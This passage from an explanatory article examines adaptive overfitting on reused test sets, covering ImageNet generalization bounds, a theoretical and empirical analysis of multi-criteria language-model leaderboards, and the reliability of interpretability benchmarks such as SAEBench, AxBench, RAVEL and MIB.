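They applied it to two ImageNet models, with n = 50,000 and a 5% risk. The errors are top-5 errors, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's top five predictions. The results depend on how they count the English words in a description and on whether the referee already knows AlexNet. The referee arguably does, because AlexNet's developers designed it on the 2010 version of the dataset and described it before the 2012 contest began.

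| Referee's knowledge and counting rule | ResNet-152 (test error 4.49%) | DenseNet-264 (test error 5.29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows AlexNet, 1 bit per character | 426 bits, at most 7.39% | 362 bits, at most 8.08% |
| Knows AlexNet, 10 bits per word | 556 bits, at most 7.89% | 454 bits, at most 8.47% |
| Does not know AlexNet, 1 bit per character | 729 bits, at most 8.49% | 741 bits, at most 9.55% |
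| Does not know AlexNet, 10 bits per word | 1,032 bits, at most 9.49% | 980 bits, at most 10.35% |

For ResNet-152, this means that population error exceeds test error by at most 2.9 to 5.0 points, even after tens of thousands of papers on ImageNet. The bound does not show that the excess is small, because even the 2.9-point limit allows a population error of 7.39%, nearly two-thirds higher than the reported error.

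The bit counts also involve judgement. Arora and Zhang count ten bits per word, assuming that about 875 words are enough to describe deep learning, by analogy with a simplified English used in aircraft maintenance manuals. They have not built the full vocabulary. Their main conclusion does not depend much on this choice, since more than doubling the length of the ResNet-152 description raises the bound by only about two points.

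The bound is much more sensitive to the number of test items. With 1,000 items instead of 50,000, the same 426-bit description and test error would guarantee only that the population error is below about 43%. Methods with many separately tuned settings also need longer descriptions, because each choice among 256 values can add eight bits.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Researchers have measured the similarity between real models and calculated description lengths for two of them. Both results give useful guarantees on ImageNet, but neither identifies the cause of the low overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt used deliberate attacks to test how having many classes affects overfitting. Their results are strong evidence about attackers but weaker evidence about ordinary developers. The data are consistent with researchers ignoring small improvements or giving older scores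 less weight, but any other behaviour that extracts little information from the scores would fit equally well.

A more direct test would check whether overfitting increases when one of the protective conditions is missing, for example by comparing competitions with very similar submissions to competitions with very different ones. Roelofs and colleagues did not design their Kaggle comparison for this. All five explanations also offer weaker guarantees as the test set shrinks. Each depends on a further condition:

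- Model similarity protects when the methods get mostly the same items right, including the methods that researchers would have tried after seeing different scores.
- Many classes protect when several answers remain plausible for the hard items, and only against strategies that use scores to work out the labels.
- Restraint protects when both researchers and their tuning software disregard improvements that chance could easily produce.
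- Fading memory protects when old scores stop influencing the code and settings that researchers inherit, as well as their decisions.
- Short descriptions protect when all the choices made since the test set's creation take up far fewer bits than there are test items.

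## Does the protection last when a benchmark reports many scores?

A test set with a single ranking stays reliable longer if researchers care only about beating the previous best, an assumption that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the leaderboard principle. Few submissions set a record, so most reveal very little about the test set.

Many benchmarks for language models, however, report separate scores for tasks such as coding, mathematics and translation, and users weigh these scores according to their needs. A method that sets no overall record may still be the best choice for someone who cares mostly about mathematics. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed that separate scores let developers learn something from many more submissions, which in the worst case removes the protection.

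### Frontier capacity

A *criterion* here is one of the scores that a benchmark reports, and a method's *profile* is its list of scores on all the criteria. A *weighting* gives each criterion a share of the total, and the shares add up to one. Suppose three methods arrive in this order:

| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
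| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If only mathematics counts, B beats A by 60 points. If both criteria count equally, C beats both A and B by 10 points. Each new method is therefore at least 10 points better than all its predecessors under some weighting. If C had scored 45% on both criteria, neither A nor B would have beaten it on both, but C still would not have been best under any weighting, because A or B always scores at least 50%.

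*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest possible sequence of this kind. Allouah and Duchi define it with error rates; in terms of accuracy, a sequence of profiles b₁, b₂, … qualifies with margin γ if every new profile bₜ has a weighting w for which

w·bₜ ≥ w·bₛ + γ for every earlier profile bₛ

where w·b is the weighted average of the scores in b. With one criterion and a margin of 20 points, the capacity is six, since a score can rise only from 0% to 100% in five steps. If users may rank methods by any one of ten criteria, but not by combinations, it is 51.

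Far more methods can rank first when users combine criteria than when they use one at a time. Suppose there are ten criteria, and each method scores 100% on five and 0% on the other five. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and any two choices share at most four criteria. If users average only the five criteria on which a method does well, it scores 100% and every other method scores at most 80%. Each of the 252 methods can therefore lead by 20 points on some combination, although they all average 50% across the ten criteria and would tie in a single overall ranking. Real methods differ less. With scores of 55% and 45%, each would lead by two points.

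### How many test items does a leaderboard need?

Allouah and Duchi consider a leaderboard that receives k submissions. With each one comes a weighting, and the leaderboard has to display the score of the best method so far under that weighting. They ask how many test items it needs to keep every displayed score within a fixed distance of the best population score, with a fixed probability of failure. If users may combine d criteria in any way, the answer lies between two limits:

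c·( log k + min(√k, e^(cd)) ) ≤ items needed ≤ C·min( e^(Cd)·(log k + d), √k )

The constants c and C do not depend on k or d. The result has three regimes:

| Number of criteria | Test items needed for k submissions |
|---|---|
| Fixed while k grows | Proportional to log k |
| Growing, but small compared with log k | Exponential in the number of criteria, up to constants and logarithms |
| At least a large enough multiple of log k | Proportional to √k |

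Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. In the √k regime, the leaderboard's task is as hard as answering k arbitrary adaptive queries, so tracking only the best method no longer helps. The upper bound for this regime also relies on added noise, so it doesn't apply to a leaderboard that publishes exact scores.

The number of criteria needed to reach this regime grows slowly, with log k, where k is the number of submissions. For 32,768 submissions, log k is only about 10. But the theorem does not give a usable value for the constant that multiplies log k, so we cannot tell from it whether five criteria or fifty would be enough on a particular benchmark.

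In a simulation with 2,000 test items, Allouah and Duchi used random predictors and a special family of profiles, and submitted up to 4,096 methods. With 36 criteria, the attacker could see how well each of the 4,095 random predictors did by chance and combine the lucky ones in a final submission. The 90th percentile of the leaderboard's error was then more than four times as high as with a single weighting. With fewer criteria, the attacker could see the results of fewer predictors, and the error was smaller.

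### Why the lower limit holds

The proof uses the leaderboard to answer adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman showed that answering k such queries to a fixed accuracy requires at least about √k items, so a leaderboard from which an analyst can obtain those answers must need at least that many items too.

She prepares a sequence of profiles in which each beats all earlier ones by a margin γ under its own weighting. Then she proceeds as follows:

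1. For her first query, she submits a method with the first profile, but shifts all its scores by a small amount that depends on the query's answer.
2. She asks for the best score under the weighting that belongs to this profile. The shift is too small to overcome the margin, so her new method comes first whatever the answer is.
3. She subtracts the known score of the unshifted profile from the displayed score and rescales the rest, which gives her an estimate of the answer.
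4. She uses this answer to choose the next query and repeats the steps with the next profile.

She can continue until the profiles run out, so the number of queries is limited to the smaller of k and the frontier capacity. The capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so a multiple of log k criteria provides enough profiles for all k queries. On a leaderboard with one fixed weighting, most of her submissions would not set a record, and she would not learn precise answers from them.

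The analyst needs to adapt only her queries and can fix all the profiles and weightings in advance. Hiding the scores does not remove the problem either. If the leaderboard reports only the approximate winner, she can submit each query alongside a method with a known score, see which wins, and narrow down the answer by repeated halving.

Restricting the weightings helps. If users can sort by single criteria but cannot combine them, capacity grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. The lower limit then reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions, whereas about log k criteria are enough when the weightings are unrestricted.

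### The Frontier Ladder

The upper limit for a small number of criteria comes from an algorithm that extends the single-score Ladder. With several criteria, an organiser cannot apply the Ladder's rule only to the weighting currently requested. Suppose she has kept method A from the table, and B arrives while the current request counts only coding. She discards B because it doesn't improve on A at coding. If the next user counts only mathematics, the leaderboard has lost its best method for that request.

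Allouah and Duchi's *Frontier Ladder* avoids this by checking all permitted weightings at once:

1. The organiser keeps a set of published profiles, initially with only the worst possible one.
2. When a submission arrives, she finds the weighting under which it improves most on the best profile in the set.
3. She compares this improvement with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
4. If the improvement is too small, the set does not change. Otherwise she adds noise to the new profile's scores and puts the noisy profile in the set.
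5. For any requested weighting, she displays the best score in the set.

Every accepted profile improves on its predecessors by a margin, so the frontier capacity limits how often the set can change. As in Thresholdout, differential privacy ensures that the analyst learns little from the many rejections, and noise protects the test items when the organiser releases something. If the capacity is too large for this to help, the organiser can instead add noise to every displayed score, which gives the √k limit.

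The use of noise follows Hardt (2017), who randomised the single-score Ladder in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. This reduced the guaranteed bound on the leaderboard error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test items. Halving the bound therefore takes roughly six times as many items instead of eight, ignoring logarithms. Hardt also found an attack that separates the new algorithm from earlier ones, both in theory and in experiments.

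The Frontier Ladder mainly shows that small numbers of criteria are manageable. Its guarantee contains unspecified constants and still grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler algorithm could preserve useful comparisons with test sets of realistic size.

### An attack on four language model benchmarks

They also tested how much an attacker could gain on four existing benchmarks: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, which share a framework for evaluating language models; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination; and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights. All four had published each model's result on each item, so the team could calculate new scores without running any models.

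The attack adapts the majority vote from two-answer competitions:

1. The team set aside some items for calibration and used them to choose two models that fail on different items. They divided the rest at random into a reused part and a held-out part.
2. They created thousands of *routers*, programs that decide which of the two models answers each prompt. These routers decided at random.
3. They submitted every router to a leaderboard based on the reused items, which revealed only some of the results.
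4. The attacker kept the routers that looked lucky and built a final one, which sends each prompt to the model that most of them had chosen.

The team compared two kinds of feedback, using the same routers in the same order. With *single-score feedback*, the leaderboard published a router's average score only if it set a record, and the attacker kept the routers that did. With *Pareto feedback*, it published a router's whole profile unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker kept the published routers whose average was better than the midpoint between the two models.

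Each benchmark had between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and each of the 250 trials divided the items differently at random. The table gives averages over the trials, except for its last row, which compares the 90th percentiles of the gap between published and held-out scores.

| | HELM Capabilities | LiveBench | HELM Lite | Open LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Real models in the ranking | 68 | 33 | 14 | 7 |
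| Reused items | 1,064 | 204 | 2,721 | 1,278 |
| Random routers revealed, single score | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.008 | 1.8 |
| Random routers revealed, Pareto | 1,018 | 529 | 12,964 | 1,787 |
| Final router's rank on reused items, Pareto | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Final router's rank on held-out items, Pareto | 5.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Extra gap with Pareto feedback | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 2.6 points | 8.5 points |

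Pareto feedback revealed hundreds or thousands of random routers, because a router that is mediocre on average often does well on some combination of criteria. A single score on HELM Lite revealed almost none, because random mixtures of two models rarely beat the best real model.

In each trial, the gap is the largest difference reached between the best average published for the reused items and the best average on the held-out items. Its 90th percentile, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 points with Pareto feedback and 4.14 with a single score. Both figures include chance differences between the two sets of items, which matter most on LiveBench, with only 204 reused and 408 held-out items. Both kinds of feedback used the same splits, so the difference of about four points is a better measure than either gap alone of what the richer feedback added.

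A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. False winners appeared in 95.2% of trials with Pareto feedback and 48.5% with a single score. No final router ranked first on the held-out items. The extra information in Pareto feedback made routers rank first on the reused items more often, but their average held-out rank was nearly the same as with a single score.

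False winners also occurred with a single score, in 0.8% to 76% of trials depending on the benchmark. The attacker usually saw only one or two record setters in that case, so much of the effect probably came from picking the best of thousands of random routers, some of which score well by chance.

The team then tried a stricter leaderboard, which published a submission only if it beat all earlier ones by a margin under some weighting of the scores. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners still appeared in 66.8% of trials with Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins made false winners rarer, but they also hid real improvements and eventually made the published scores less accurate.

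### Would ordinary developers run into this?

Allouah and Duchi do not claim that they would. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and their experiment made the attack easier in several ways. They picked two models with complementary errors and submitted thousands of random combinations of them, which no developer would expect to be an improvement. On LiveBench and Open LLM, one of the two models already ranked first on the full benchmark, so the final router needed little luck to overtake it. But they adapted only once, in the last submission.

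The results do weaken one explanation for the reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, which is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers respond only to clear improvements. Such restraint may protect a test set when everyone looks at one accuracy score, as on ImageNet, but it may not when each developer can look for gains on a different combination of tasks. The replications and competitions mostly tested reuse of a single headline score, so they provide little evidence about benchmarks that report many.

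Other protections may remain, but the attack also got around two of them. The first is similarity between the systems being compared. The two models' scores differed by about 15 to 27 points per item on average, and two random routers send the same prompt to different models only half the time, so the routers' results should agree on very roughly 87% to 92% of items. The attack worked even though this is at least as much agreement as Mania and colleagues found among ImageNet models. The second is a large number of possible answers, which would not have helped because the router only had to choose between two models' answers.

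The final router has no short description. Rebuilding it requires knowing which of the many random routers to keep, whereas the recipe for an ordinary method usually fits into far fewer bits. This may be the most important difference between the attack and normal research, but Allouah and Duchi did not measure it. To find out how often ordinary development causes the problem, they propose tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items. Nobody has yet done this for the four benchmarks.

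Returning to a single score would remove some of the danger, but users who care about one task could no longer compare models on it. Choosing a single ranking is also difficult. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that natural ways of merging several metrics can produce incoherent rankings, or rankings that change when someone adds or removes a model. They also identify conditions under which the impossibility results behind this problem do not apply, so a combined ranking can still be reasonable on some benchmarks.

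The closest later work, *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026), keeps the criteria separate, but its aim is different. It tries to find all the models that no other model beats on every criterion, using as few human judgements as possible. Its algorithm gathers more votes on the models whose status is still uncertain and stops when it can identify the whole set with a chosen level of confidence. In one application to coding, mathematics and instruction following, it identified three such models. The method compares a fixed list of models using new votes, so its guarantee does not cover developers who keep changing their models in response to scores on the same test items.

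## How do interpretability suites differ from ImageNet?

ImageNet has one task, 50,000 validation images and one headline accuracy. Interpretability suites usually have several tasks, far fewer test items per task and many scores. *RAVEL* (Jing Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, from other facts about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting concepts in a model's activations and of *steering* the model, which means changing the activations to bring a chosen concept into its answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SAEs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that find circuits and methods that locate a variable inside a model.

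| | RAVEL | AxBench | SAEBench | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | Four public models and one with a known circuit |
| Tasks | Isolating attributes of entities | Detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of four layers | Eight metrics, several built on one to five datasets | Four, plus RAVEL in one track |
| Test items | 3,000 in SAEBench's version, 1,000 in MIB's | About 72 passages and five scored instructions per concept | 1,000 per probing task | 50 to 1,188 per private test set |

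### What the suites contain

In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, an experimenter takes the part of the activations for Tokyo that the method has chosen and copies it into those for Paris. The method does well if the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the method makes the intended change and how well it avoids side effects.

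AxBench gives most methods 144 labelled training examples per concept. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is their harmonic mean. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths for each concept, choose the best on five instructions and score it on five others, so choosing the strength does not inflate the final score.

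For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs. They varied the number of directions from about 4,000 to 65,000 and the average number active at once from 20 to about 1,000. Two of the eight metrics need no labelled concepts. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and the other how well a second language model can describe what activates a direction. The other six are more specific:

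- *Sparse probing* trains a probe on only a few SAE directions. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, on professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on misleading data, for example texts in which every professor is male and every nurse female. It removes the directions most related to gender and measures how much better the probe then recognises the profession. The metric uses four pairs of classes from each of two datasets.
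- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the directions for one class and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse. It uses five classes from each of the same two datasets.
- *Feature absorption* looks for gaps in a concept, such as a direction for "starts with S" that fails on a few words because other directions have taken them over.
- *Unlearning* tests whether removing directions can erase dangerous biological knowledge and leave other knowledge intact.
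- RAVEL is the sixth.

SCR reports the share of the possible improvement that removing the directions achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If the misled probe scores 60%, removal raises the score to 70%, and a probe trained directly on professions scores 95%, then SCR is (70 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 0.29.

Several metrics also have their own settings. Sparse probing can use one, two or five directions, while SCR and TPP can remove 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500. For unlearning, SAEBench tries 16 combinations of three settings, keeps those with an accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated questions, and reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions. This is the best of up to 16 noisy results, so selection somewhat inflates the measured unlearning.

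MIB's circuit track asks a method to rank a model's components and connections by their importance for a task. The evaluation keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, and calculates for each circuit

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(model) − m(nothing) )

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would be right for an altered prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. One metric is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. Both combine results across circuit sizes, so a researcher cannot gain by reporting only the best-scoring size.

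MIB also has a public and private split, and researchers have to upload their results to a leaderboard for a score on the private items. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the sizes for a community competition built on MIB:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
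| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science questions, challenging | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

In indirect object identification, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The private test set for this task is 20 times as large as the one for multiple-choice questions in the same suite.

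### Tasks are a sample too

A claim that one SAE design is better than another is usually about concepts in general, but an interpretability suite tests only a few, such as professions and product reviews. Its results therefore have sampling error from both the choice of tasks and the choice of items within each task. Adding more items per task reduces only the error from the choice of items.

Suppose a researcher compares two methods on T tasks with n items each. Let τ be the standard deviation, across possible tasks, of the true difference between the methods, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference on single items. If she draws the tasks at random, the standard error of the average difference is

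√( τ²/T + s²/(T·n) )

The first term does not contain n, so even unlimited items leave an error of τ/√T. For illustration, let τ be five points, and let the methods be equally accurate and agree on 85% of items, which makes s about 39 points. The table gives the standard error in percentage points:

| Tasks | 50 items each | 1,000 items each | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
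| 5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 113 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these figures, 113 tasks of 50 items give about five times the precision of two tasks of 1,000 items. The task counts match the numbers of datasets in SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that SCR and TPP use two datasets, sparse probing uses five, and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing, uses 113.

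Real suites fit the formula only roughly. SAEBench's 35 probing tasks count as somewhere between 5 and 35 independent draws, because tasks from the same dataset share a source of text. Designers also don't choose tasks at random. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled metrics can test only concepts with reliable labels, a small part of what a language model represents. AxBench has many more items, with 500 concepts per layer, but they come from one automatic labelling process that tends to produce labels about single words and miss more abstract ideas.

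Results can also depend on which language model is used, so the choice of models adds another level of sampling. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, had the highest SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B but showed no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well.

None of this matters if a researcher only wants to know how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John. Enough fresh sentences can answer that question, because that task is all she is studying. But if she presents her method as a general way of finding circuits, she has a sample of only one task, however many sentences she tests.

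A method can also become specialized to a suite's tasks. A circuit finder tuned for years on indirect object identification might do as well on new sentences of that form as on the test sentences, yet fail on other tasks. A private test set for the same task would not reveal this, because the population score is just as high as the test score. For the same reason, it is not adaptive overfitting in the usual sense. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated study of the same tasks can lead to progress on a narrow range of problems. They chose two of MIB's four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

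### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

In mainstream suites, the choice of tasks can greatly affect how models rank. *The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranked 55 language models by their scores on every subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite for language understanding. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed.

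The same analysis covers three other suites:

| Suite | Methods | Tasks | Effect of changing the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark | 32 | 19 | Natural, specialist and structured images each had a different winner |
| Long Range Arena, on long inputs | 11 | 6 | The overall winner came first on none of the single tasks listed |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 46 | Rankings on single games had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the overall ranking |

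On Long Range Arena, dropping one task also changed the winner in two of the four cases listed. Some of these changes probably reflect near ties, because scores on a subset of tasks are noisier than on the full suite and many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design. But a researcher using a suite with only two or five datasets has little chance of noticing that the winner depends on which datasets it includes.

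In SAEBench, the ranking of designs similarly depends on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight metrics but did worse than two other designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The ReLU SAE, the oldest design, was the worst at reconstruction, but its larger and less sparse versions gave the best results when the probe could use only one direction.

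### Do ImageNet's protections hold here?

Comparisons between models are more reliable when the models make similar errors, and ImageNet models agree on about 85% of images. Probes on SAEs may also make similar errors. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on identical text in the same order, so probes on two SAEs for the same model probably misjudge many of the same biographies. This is a guess, because they published average scores but not item-by-item agreement.

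High agreement between methods is less likely in AxBench, which compares prompts, fine-tuned models, probes and SAEs. Average steering scores range from 0.03 to 0.89, and methods that far apart must often receive different ratings for the same instruction. Noise is unlikely to reverse the ranking when the gap is that large. Low agreement matters more when two very different kinds of method have nearly equal scores.

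These suites get little protection from *many classes*, because their tasks have few. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and AxBench's concept detection all use yes-or-no labels. MIB's multiple-choice questions have four possible answers, and its circuit metrics measure the model's preference between two answers. This condition may not matter much, since the Kaggle competitions with two classes also showed little overfitting. In SAEBench and AxBench the labels are public, so nobody would need to recover them from scores.

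Interpretability suites differ from ImageNet most in how little they limit feedback. SAEBench runs on the researcher's own computer, takes under two hours per SAE on one consumer graphics card and returns exact scores. Karvonen and colleagues designed it for rapid iteration and list tuning training settings among its uses. Nobody counts the evaluations, and only the researcher's own judgement stops her from keeping an improvement that is due to chance.

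MIB is better protected against test-set reuse because researchers get scores on its private test items through a leaderboard. A researcher's public test scores may become inflated while she develops her method, but her private scores can still be accurate if she submits rarely. AxBench has an intermediate level of protection. Its rule for choosing steering strengths keeps that choice separate from final scoring, but its data is public, so a researcher can still redesign her method after seeing the final scores.

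*Brief methods* favour interpretability suites more, at least for SAEs. An SAE has millions of weights, but someone who knows the design and a few settings can train an equivalent one from public text. Five settings with 16 possible values each give about a million recipes, so 20 bits can specify any one of them. The difficulty is the small number of test items. For a million methods fixed in advance, the error bound is 1.3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images but about 42 points on the 50 items of MIB's multiple-choice task.

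For other methods, the length of the description depends on how the researcher made her choices. Listing which of 14 steering strengths AxBench selected for each of 500 concepts would take about 1,900 bits. But anyone can repeat the selection on the instructions set aside for it, so describing the rule is enough. An MIB submission gives importance scores for thousands of components, which a short algorithm applied to the training data can reproduce. A researcher who picked SAE directions or connections by hand after looking at test scores would have no such short description of her choices.

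SAEBench most clearly lacks the protection of a single score. Karvonen and colleagues reject a combined score because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary. They also advise testing each design at several levels of sparsity, which guards against a lucky result at one level but adds to the number of scores. Even the main setting for a single metric can vary. For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues focus on removing 20 directions, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. A new SAE that does not lead overall may still lead on one metric, at one sparsity and with one number of directions removed. It is not known whether ordinary SAE development comes close to the worst case for benchmarks with many scores.

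### A small community

The small number of participants is somewhat reassuring. Four teams entered ten methods in the MIB shared task, whereas every Kaggle competition that Roelofs and colleagues studied had at least 1,000 submissions. Teams cannot learn much about the private items from ten methods if each team submits only a few times. This does not apply to evaluations on the public test set or on local copies of other suites, because those evaluations leave no record.

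Having few participants also means having few independent checks. Three of the four teams worked on circuits, and the one that worked on locating variables had no other entrant to compete against. The circuit results cover 11 combinations of model and task, but of the five new entries in Arad and colleagues' table, four have scores for only three combinations and the fifth has scores for nine. The table therefore doesn't show whether most of the entries would keep their advantage on the other combinations. ImageNet, by contrast, had many groups that ran one another's models and eventually rebuilt the test set.

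The same people also often design both the suites and the methods that do well on them:

| Suite | Method with a leading result | Link to the suite |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Multi-task distributed alignment search (DAS), best overall | Introduced in the same paper |
| AxBench | ReFT-r1, best at steering once prompting and the fine-tuning baselines are set aside | Introduced in the same paper |
| SAEBench | Matryoshka SAE, best on five of eight metrics | Neel Nanda is a co-author of both |
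| MIB | DAS, best at locating variables | Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both |

Some interpretability suites share authors with each other or with the methods they test. SAEBench compares seven SAE designs, five of which its authors helped develop. Geiger and Huang co-wrote RAVEL, AxBench and MIB. The shared-task report has eight authors, four of whom also co-wrote MIB. Yaniv Nikankin, whose team entered the competition, is another MIB co-author.

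In a young field, it is natural for the people who know the methods best to design the suites, and the results do not always favour their own work. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompting beat their own method, ReFT-r1, at steering by 0.89 to 0.54. Karvonen and Rager, who worked on SAEBench, also helped to design the p-annealing SAE, which came second to last on reconstruction at high sparsity. Chanin, another author of SAEBench, later recommended that researchers stop using two of its metrics.

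Some methods were developed alongside the tests used to evaluate them, though this overlap does not show that anyone favoured their own method. Readers could better judge ReFT-r1's score if they knew how many versions its designers tried, since an outside team would usually have had fewer chances to adjust its method to AxBench.

An outside check of AxBench shows how much SAE steering scores can depend on the way directions are selected and labelled. In AxBench, SAEs had an average steering score of 0.17, compared with 0.62 for LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and label the SAE directions differently, and reports that SAEs then came close to LoRA. Wu and colleagues had already suspected that poor labels held the SAEs back, but their own attempt to select directions with labelled data did not improve steering.

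The new result usefully corrects the original ranking, but it is also adaptive reuse, because Jørgensen and Hansen designed their method in response to published AxBench scores. In a small field, the same study often has to serve as both an independent check and another round of development. Testing on concepts that neither team had used would help to show whether the new method is better in general or only fits the old concepts better.

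### Young suites and SAEs trained without labels

Researchers have had little time to overfit to the interpretability suites. AxBench and SAEBench appeared in early 2025, whereas researchers had tuned on ImageNet for almost ten years before its replication. But a new suite can contain old tasks. MIB includes indirect object identification, which researchers have studied since 2022, and the people who developed the later circuit-finding methods in MIB knew the task well. MIB's private test set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data, which guards against memorising particular words, but the sentences have the same form.

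The way SAEs are trained gives better protection. Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of general text to reconstruct activations from a few directions. This training never uses the suite's labels, so the SAE cannot memorise which biographies belong to nurses. Test scores can influence the SAE only when a researcher uses them to choose its design or settings, or to decide which finished SAE to keep. SAEBench also scores the same SAE on all its metrics, so a change that only fits the 1,000 test items of one probing task is unlikely to help on the other metrics.

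This protection weakens when a researcher uses the SAE to remove a concept or steer a model. She has to choose particular directions, often using labelled examples, and she can revise that choice after every test. Probes, DAS and ReFT-r1 learn from labelled examples from the start. Their training data should be separate from the test items, but a researcher can still fit the method to the test scores each time she revises it.

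## What do audits of interpretability suites show?

A method's score on an interpretability suite can mislead because of noise, an invalid metric, unrepresentative tasks, or adaptive overfitting. Most of the evidence about interpretability suites concerns the first three.

### Reseed noise in SAEBench

In May 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics: sparse probing, its larger successor sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and the automated descriptions of SAE directions. He first measured *reseed noise*, the spread in scores when the same SAE is evaluated repeatedly with only the random seed changed. He ran each metric five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 directions, trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, and switched off the reuse of stored activations so that the runs were independent.

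If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate s, so he used the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. For 95% confidence this gives

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 × s

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
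| sae-probes, 5 directions | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 directions | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 direction | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 directions removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 directions removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
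| TPP, 50 directions removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 directions removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

A single run per SAE can reveal a difference of about one percentage point on sae-probes, on the overall RAVEL score, or on sparse probing with five directions. TPP is much noisier relative to its score. With 10 directions removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

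RAVEL's overall score is the average of two parts, one for making the intended change and one for avoiding side effects. Each part has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the average varies by only 0.001. The errors in the two parts must almost cancel, so runs that record more of the intended changes also record more side effects.

Chanin repeated the test on a smaller Gemma SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The metrics that were noisy on one SAE were mostly noisy on the others, but the amount of noise sometimes differed a lot. With 500 directions removed, SCR's standard deviation was 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2. A threshold calculated for one SAE is therefore only a rough guide for another.

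All five runs used the same SAE and datasets, so reseed noise doesn't include the variation that would come from retraining the SAE or choosing different tasks.

### Can the metrics separate similar SAEs?

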